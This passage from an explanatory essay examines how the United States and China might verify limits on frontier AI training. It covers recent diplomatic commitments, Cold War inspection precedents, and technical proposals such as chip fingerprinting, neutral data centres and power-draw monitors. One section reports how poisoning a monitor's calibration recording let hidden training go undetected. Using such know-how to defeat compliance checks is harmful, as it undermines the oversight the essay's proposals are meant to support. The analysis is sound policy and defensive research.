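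Bessent gave the fullest American version on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much weaker, because it would not cover a drone that chose its own target in a small clash, and would allow a commander to approve a campaign in which machines then made all the smaller decisions. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, which the report does not specify. The reported Chinese wording is about keeping AI under human control in general.

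Nobody could check this promise by inspecting the weapons, since the same drone can fly with or without a person approving each strike. Whether technical methods could verify other limits on AI is a separate question.

| Commitment | What it provides | What remains undefined | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may shape the advice they receive | Nobody |
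| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing methods | What either side must reveal | Nobody |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warnings to the other government | Which incidents, how soon, with what information | Nobody; each side reports on itself |
| Military AI, November 2026, as described by Bessent | A person is involved in major military action | "Major" and "involved"; the other safeguards | Nobody |
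| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls and audits at six American companies | Testing methods and standards | External auditors, who report to the company's board |

The military agreement is the least well-supported entry, because it depends on one official's description of a private conversation. The two governments could still publish a text that defines its terms. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

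### Motives

These statements do not prove why either government avoids stronger commitments. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". His opinion is some evidence because he took part in the diplomacy, but he was describing the other side's thinking. The Chinese delegation's behaviour in Switzerland fits his interpretation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Beijing cared more about getting chips than about a danger it considered remote.

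Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, attributed the modest results to the state of the AI race. VOA reported that he thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. On that view, neither country wants a limit now, because the United States would lose its lead and China would lose its chance to close the gap. Trump has said as much about the United States. That China reasons this way is still a guess, though a reasonable one given its five-year plan.

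The two governments barely mention fear of inspectors in their public statements, but this does not mean they would accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union explained their objections in detail only in response to specific inspection proposals, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had to respond to one for AI.

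## Which of the Cold War reasons apply to AI?

Neither government has yet had to answer a detailed proposal to inspect its AI. Since mid-2025, however, several research groups have proposed in detail how rivals could check each other's compliance with a limit on frontier AI, and engineers have started to test some of the equipment. Most of this work assumes the limit would be a cap on training.

Training uses data to adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, until they form a working model. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the parties to a cap would usually choose a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation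 becomes possible, and check all the computing above it.

| Cold War reason for refusing | Force for frontier AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors would learn military secrets | Stronger | A rival could use a stolen model at once, although a computer can check a model without showing it to anyone |
| Each side could monitor from outside | Weaker | Satellites can find a data centre but not what its chips are doing |
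| No outsider was impartial | About the same | Few people outside the leading companies have the skills |
| Governments wanted to judge compliance themselves | Stronger | The rules are harder to define, and a violation may take only days |
| The leader would lose its advantage | Weaker than in 1946 | The American lead is short, and a cap would bind both sides at once |
| Companies would lose trade secrets | Different | Companies own the most important secrets but already admit some outside testers |

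### Secrets a rival could use at once

Knowing the location of a Soviet launch pad in 1960 would have helped the United States only in a war, and would not have given it a missile. A spy who copies the weights of a frontier model has the model itself, and a government with enough chips could soon be running it. The owner may not notice the theft, because it still has the original files. Training methods are also valuable, because they can save a rival months of expensive experiments.

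*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, separates what states would declare about owning chips from what they would declare about using them. A declaration of use would cover model weights, data and code, an AI company's most valuable assets. A list of data centres is much less sensitive, and the superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were.

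Armed forces that relied on AI might still want to hide their chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a study led from Oxford University, suggests sealing them in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container before its owner moved it to a secret place, and sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. The study also describes how a rival might find the container by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the sensors registered it. It calls the whole idea speculative.

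AI secrets are easier to protect than missile secrets in one respect, because they are computer files. A machine can examine them, report a result and erase its copy, whereas an inspector who has seen inside a warhead will remember it.

### What satellites can and cannot show

The 1972 agreements relied on satellites to count silos, which have only one use. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

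Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, but states have still limited some of it, including warships and rockets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features decide how hard a technology is to limit. One is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets the inspectors will see. Missile silos were easy to limit on both counts, but frontier AI is difficult on both because the same chips serve banks, laboratories and armies.

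Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. A government could build a data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility, or spread a training run over many small sites. Each of these ways of hiding the work needs more builders and suppliers, so more people could reveal it. Intelligence agencies might recruit some of them or intercept their messages, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how reliable this would be.

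National technical means alone would probably not be enough to verify a training cap, although they were the superpowers' first choice for strategic weapons. Washington and Beijing would have to accept something more intrusive or go without a cap.

### A cap at one data centre

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has published the most detailed draft of a cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

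Suppose the United States and China adopt the ban, and one data centre holds 10,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (round figures for illustration). Together the chips perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a run using all of them would reach the cap in 200,000 seconds, or a little over two days.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ways of checking into three groups: those that need little or no access, such as satellites; those that need the suspected state's permission, such as visits by inspectors; and those that depend on rules about hardware, such as tamper-resistant records of chip use.

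| Method | What it would prove | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how big it is | Little that the host could have hidden | What the chips compute; well-hidden sites |
| Visiting inspector | How many chips are present, and whether the number matches the declaration | The site's layout, equipment and security, and much more if the inspector reads the code | A run that took place between visits |
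| Tamper-resistant record | What the chips ran, and how much computing it took | Only a verdict if the system works, and possibly everything if it leaks | Chips that the record does not cover |

An inspector who came once a month would see that the chips were busy but find no trace of a two-day run that had ended three weeks earlier. The operator's logs might show the run, but the operator could have edited them. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, then replace some visits with tamper-resistant devices once these existed. Soviet delegates refused a similar arrangement, resident inspectors, in 1947.

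A perfect record at one site would give no information about chips elsewhere. The draft therefore bans keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 NVIDIA H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Under the assumptions above, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

The cap would also weaken over time. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap. If the trend continued, a developer could legally match R1 in about 15 months. They propose restricting research into better methods as well, and checking this through intelligence, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Questioning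 these people would be a new source of collateral information, because they know the methods their companies most want to protect.

### How to check a model without seeing it

Harack and colleagues describe a system in which computers would do most of the work of an inspector who reports only a verdict:

1. While the chips work, equipment in the data centre computes a short code from the programs, data and weights. The code acts as a fingerprint. It identifies a file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.
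2. The other side receives the fingerprints, which tell it nothing about the contents.
3. The operator later sends the files in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and keep under watch.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints and test them against the rules.
5. The computers report the result to both sides and erase the files.

The fingerprints stop the operator from running one program and submitting another. Some existing chips could produce them with a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a program uses it. Alternatively, new devices in the data centre's network could fingerprint all the traffic.

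This system checks the work an operator declares. Baker and colleagues point out that a state must confirm that the declared work took place and was legal, that known data centres did no other work, and that no large data centre is hidden. A state that cheats will exploit whichever of these the other side checks worst.

They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and separate sensors that measure power use, for example. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, depend on people. Whistleblowing might work because frontier AI needs large teams. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Teams could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

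### What the tests have found

Little of this equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. That month, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought separate devices might take only months to design and install, while new chip features might take several years.

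Some parts already work on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used confidential computing in a pilot with the American company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model for safety without exposing either side's data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using confidential computing to prove to a regulator what a chip has been doing still needs research and development.

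Power sensors have had a more demanding test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, answered queries or trained a model. Earlier software had learned to recognise training from examples, and it did worse when operators disguised the training in ways the examples did not include. Kimpson instead built a monitor using only recordings of permitted work (idling and answering queries) and had it flag anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the answers, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

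The weak point was the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will then classify training as normal. In one test, mixing about 90 seconds of training into the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to hide a disguised run completely. The monitor raised no alarms on permitted work and still caught undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with undisguised training would have concluded that it was working.

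The experiment covered one chip and a very small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. Its results are encouraging but are not evidence that a government could monitor a site with tens of thousands of chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that the limit is much tighter if the inspecting side can also re-run the declared work.

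### Who trusts the device?

The American company NVIDIA designs many of the chips that a record would depend on, and the Chinese company Huawei makes some of the alternatives. Each government would have to believe that the other country's industry had not built in a secret way to falsify the record or steal the data. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

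A separate monitoring device can be simpler. Engineers could build it with older manufacturing methods that both sides understand, and the two governments could make it together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre and the outside world without any processor that both sides must trust. Soviet officials accepted the American-designed scanner at Votkinsk, but it measured only one length on a missile, whereas a device that handles a frontier model's weights has access to the data centre's most valuable secret.

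The inspecting side wants to keep its test questions secret so that the operator cannot prepare for them, but the operator may fear that a secret test will copy its model. Harack and colleagues propose letting both sides read the test programs beforehand and allowing only a tiny amount of information out. When a case needs human judgement, an assessor could work in a sealed building and report a one-word result, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Because the assessor would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or AI company for some years or, in extreme cases, live in isolation. Harack and colleagues doubt that isolation would be workable except in rare crises.

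A machine would be easier to trust than an inspector, since an inspector's loyalties can change and both sides could examine the machine's design before it held any secrets. It would not settle every dispute, because a government told only that its rival had failed a test could not show anyone why, and the rival could blame a fault in the machine. If the neutral data centre stood in one of the two countries, that country's government could also seize it.

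### Who would staff and pay for it?

The consultants of 1946 expected an atomic inspectorate to have trouble recruiting. An AI inspectorate would too, because it would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Many of its experts would come from those companies and might hope to go back. If it recruited equally from American and Chinese laboratories, it would resemble the test-ban organisation of 1960, in which each side wanted its own people at every post.

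*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes leaving the audits to an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes already employ people with the right skills, but they are government bodies, so a Chinese official would have reason to see the American one as a branch of the American state. Funding is also a problem. If the United States and China paid most of the budget, either could threaten to withhold its share, and if AI companies paid, they would be financing their own inspectors.

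An AI inspectorate would also depend on governments for intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors looking for hidden data centres would probably rely on American tips about China and Chinese tips about the United States. UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence in Iraq, and American intelligence exploited its access. Automated checks would reduce what the staff could leak about declared sites but would do little to help them find undeclared ones.

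### Is there time for a ruling?

The superpowers spent six years arguing about a radar that took years to build, while the data centre in the example could break the cap over a weekend. The evidence would often be ambiguous. A sensor might raise an alarm because an operator had begun a secret training run or installed new software. The rule might also be unclear. If an operator stopped a run just below the cap and resumed it later, the parties would have to decide whether that counted as one run or two.

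Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side respond to ambiguous evidence in steps: ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand closer checks, ask for some chips to stop work, and finally impose partial penalties. The Standing Consultative Commission worked similarly at its best. But asking questions could take weeks, and by then the operator might have finished the model and copied it elsewhere. A state also could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy, whereas the Soviet Union could tear down its radar in view of satellites.

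A low cap would allow more time. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, so a run slightly above the limit should not be an emergency.

Governments could also avoid the delay by requiring permission in advance. Harack and colleagues describe chips that would run at full power only with a valid licence, so the chips would enforce the rule before anyone broke it. But whoever issued the licences could switch off a country's AI. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action, which would protect each country against abuse by the others. But if those parties included both the United States and China, the veto would return, because either could refuse to approve action against itself.

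### A short lead instead of a monopoly

The American lead in AI is much smaller than the atomic lead of 1946. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. President Trump has claimed a lead of at least a year. Both are rough guesses, and the lead in released models may differ from the lead in unreleased ones.

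A short lead is less worth protecting. There would also be less dispute over which side acts first. Baruch's plan asked one side to open its territory while the other kept its bombs until later, but a training cap could bind both countries on the same day.

Some of the sequence problem would remain, because both countries would have to declare their chips before anyone could check the cap. China's declaration might show how many restricted American chips its companies had obtained despite export controls, and Washington could use that information to tighten those controls and then abandon the talks. The early uranium survey that Baruch proposed would have given the United States a similar opportunity.

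The country that is behind in AI may dislike a cap as much as the leader does. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so the country with the better models when the cap began would keep its advantage for a time. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse the 1964 freeze.

### Companies already admit some testers

Companies also owned secrets in the Cold War. During the INF talks, and again over the biological weapons protocol, American officials worried that inspectors would see those secrets. But governments were the main customers for missiles and decided who could enter the plants. AI companies sell to the public and develop their most valuable technology largely with private money.

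They have also become used to some outside scrutiny. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post on the personal blog tomsmilton, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Harack and colleagues mention that Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code under tight physical control. Huawei's case is especially relevant because a Chinese company let British officials check its products for security flaws.

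These arrangements are very different from inspection by a rival. The companies agreed to them to win customers or reassure friendly governments. Testing how a model behaves also does not show how much computing was used to make it. An American company that shares a model with British officials might go to court to keep Chinese officials out.

Some companies could still gain from verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries because it cannot see how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that chipmakers might be able to sell more if the government could check how the chips are used. Missile manufacturers had no comparable reason to want inspectors.

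### An agency, a pair or no treaty

People who want an international agency argue that the dangers of advanced AI would cross borders, so every country has an interest in checks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported an AI body modelled on the IAEA. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the IAEA's methods to see which could work for AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has written a brief on how outsiders could confirm the way developers train and test their systems.

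Critics of an AI inspectorate can point out that the IAEA lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to show it. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to inspect the two leading powers in the field where they compete. Supporters could reply that a neutral data centre would let the agency check a model without its staff seeing it. That would address the fear of spies, but both governments would still want to judge compliance for themselves.

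Advocates of bilateral checks accept this wish. In the MIRI draft, a council governs the agreement. Its members are at first only the United States and China, but it can admit others. A technical body coordinates the checks, and the rules specifically support the two countries in verifying each other independently. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo argues that the right technology would let the two countries slow down without having to trust each other. Amodo is an interested party, since it builds this kind of equipment and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment.

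One objection is that two countries cannot contain AI alone. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement limited to the United States and China to hold only until another country caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore propose recruiting nearly every other state, and using sanctions or stronger measures against those that refuse. The United States and China would write the rules for all these states and judge whether they were followed. Baker and colleagues think a country with weak intelligence services might accept this, trusting each of the two to catch the other's violations because it would want to. That would fail if the two agreed to overlook each other's cheating, and there would be no third party to settle a dispute between them over an ambiguous case.

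Opponents of any treaty argue that staying ahead is better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) studies how to check a treaty, but it concedes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can preserve its lead through strict controls on chip exports and very strong protection of model weights. This approach would spare American companies from foreign inspectors, and it fits the Trump administration's hostility to international control.

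The argument depends on a lead that may be only months long and could end with one successful theft. It also assumes that the main danger comes from a rival. Scher and colleagues worry most that developers will lose control of a system more capable than people, which could happen in the leading country as easily as in any other. Someone who thinks such a loss of control is unlikely will find the case for a treaty much weaker, however well the sensors and fingerprints work.

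Even governments that prefer to race could prepare for a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which advises on a single American government project to build advanced AI, recommends that Washington fund a separate verification programme, including a defence contract with NVIDIA, so that it can still slow down by agreement. If Harack and colleagues are right about how long verification takes to prepare, a government that waited until it wanted a treaty might need up to five more years before it could check compliance.
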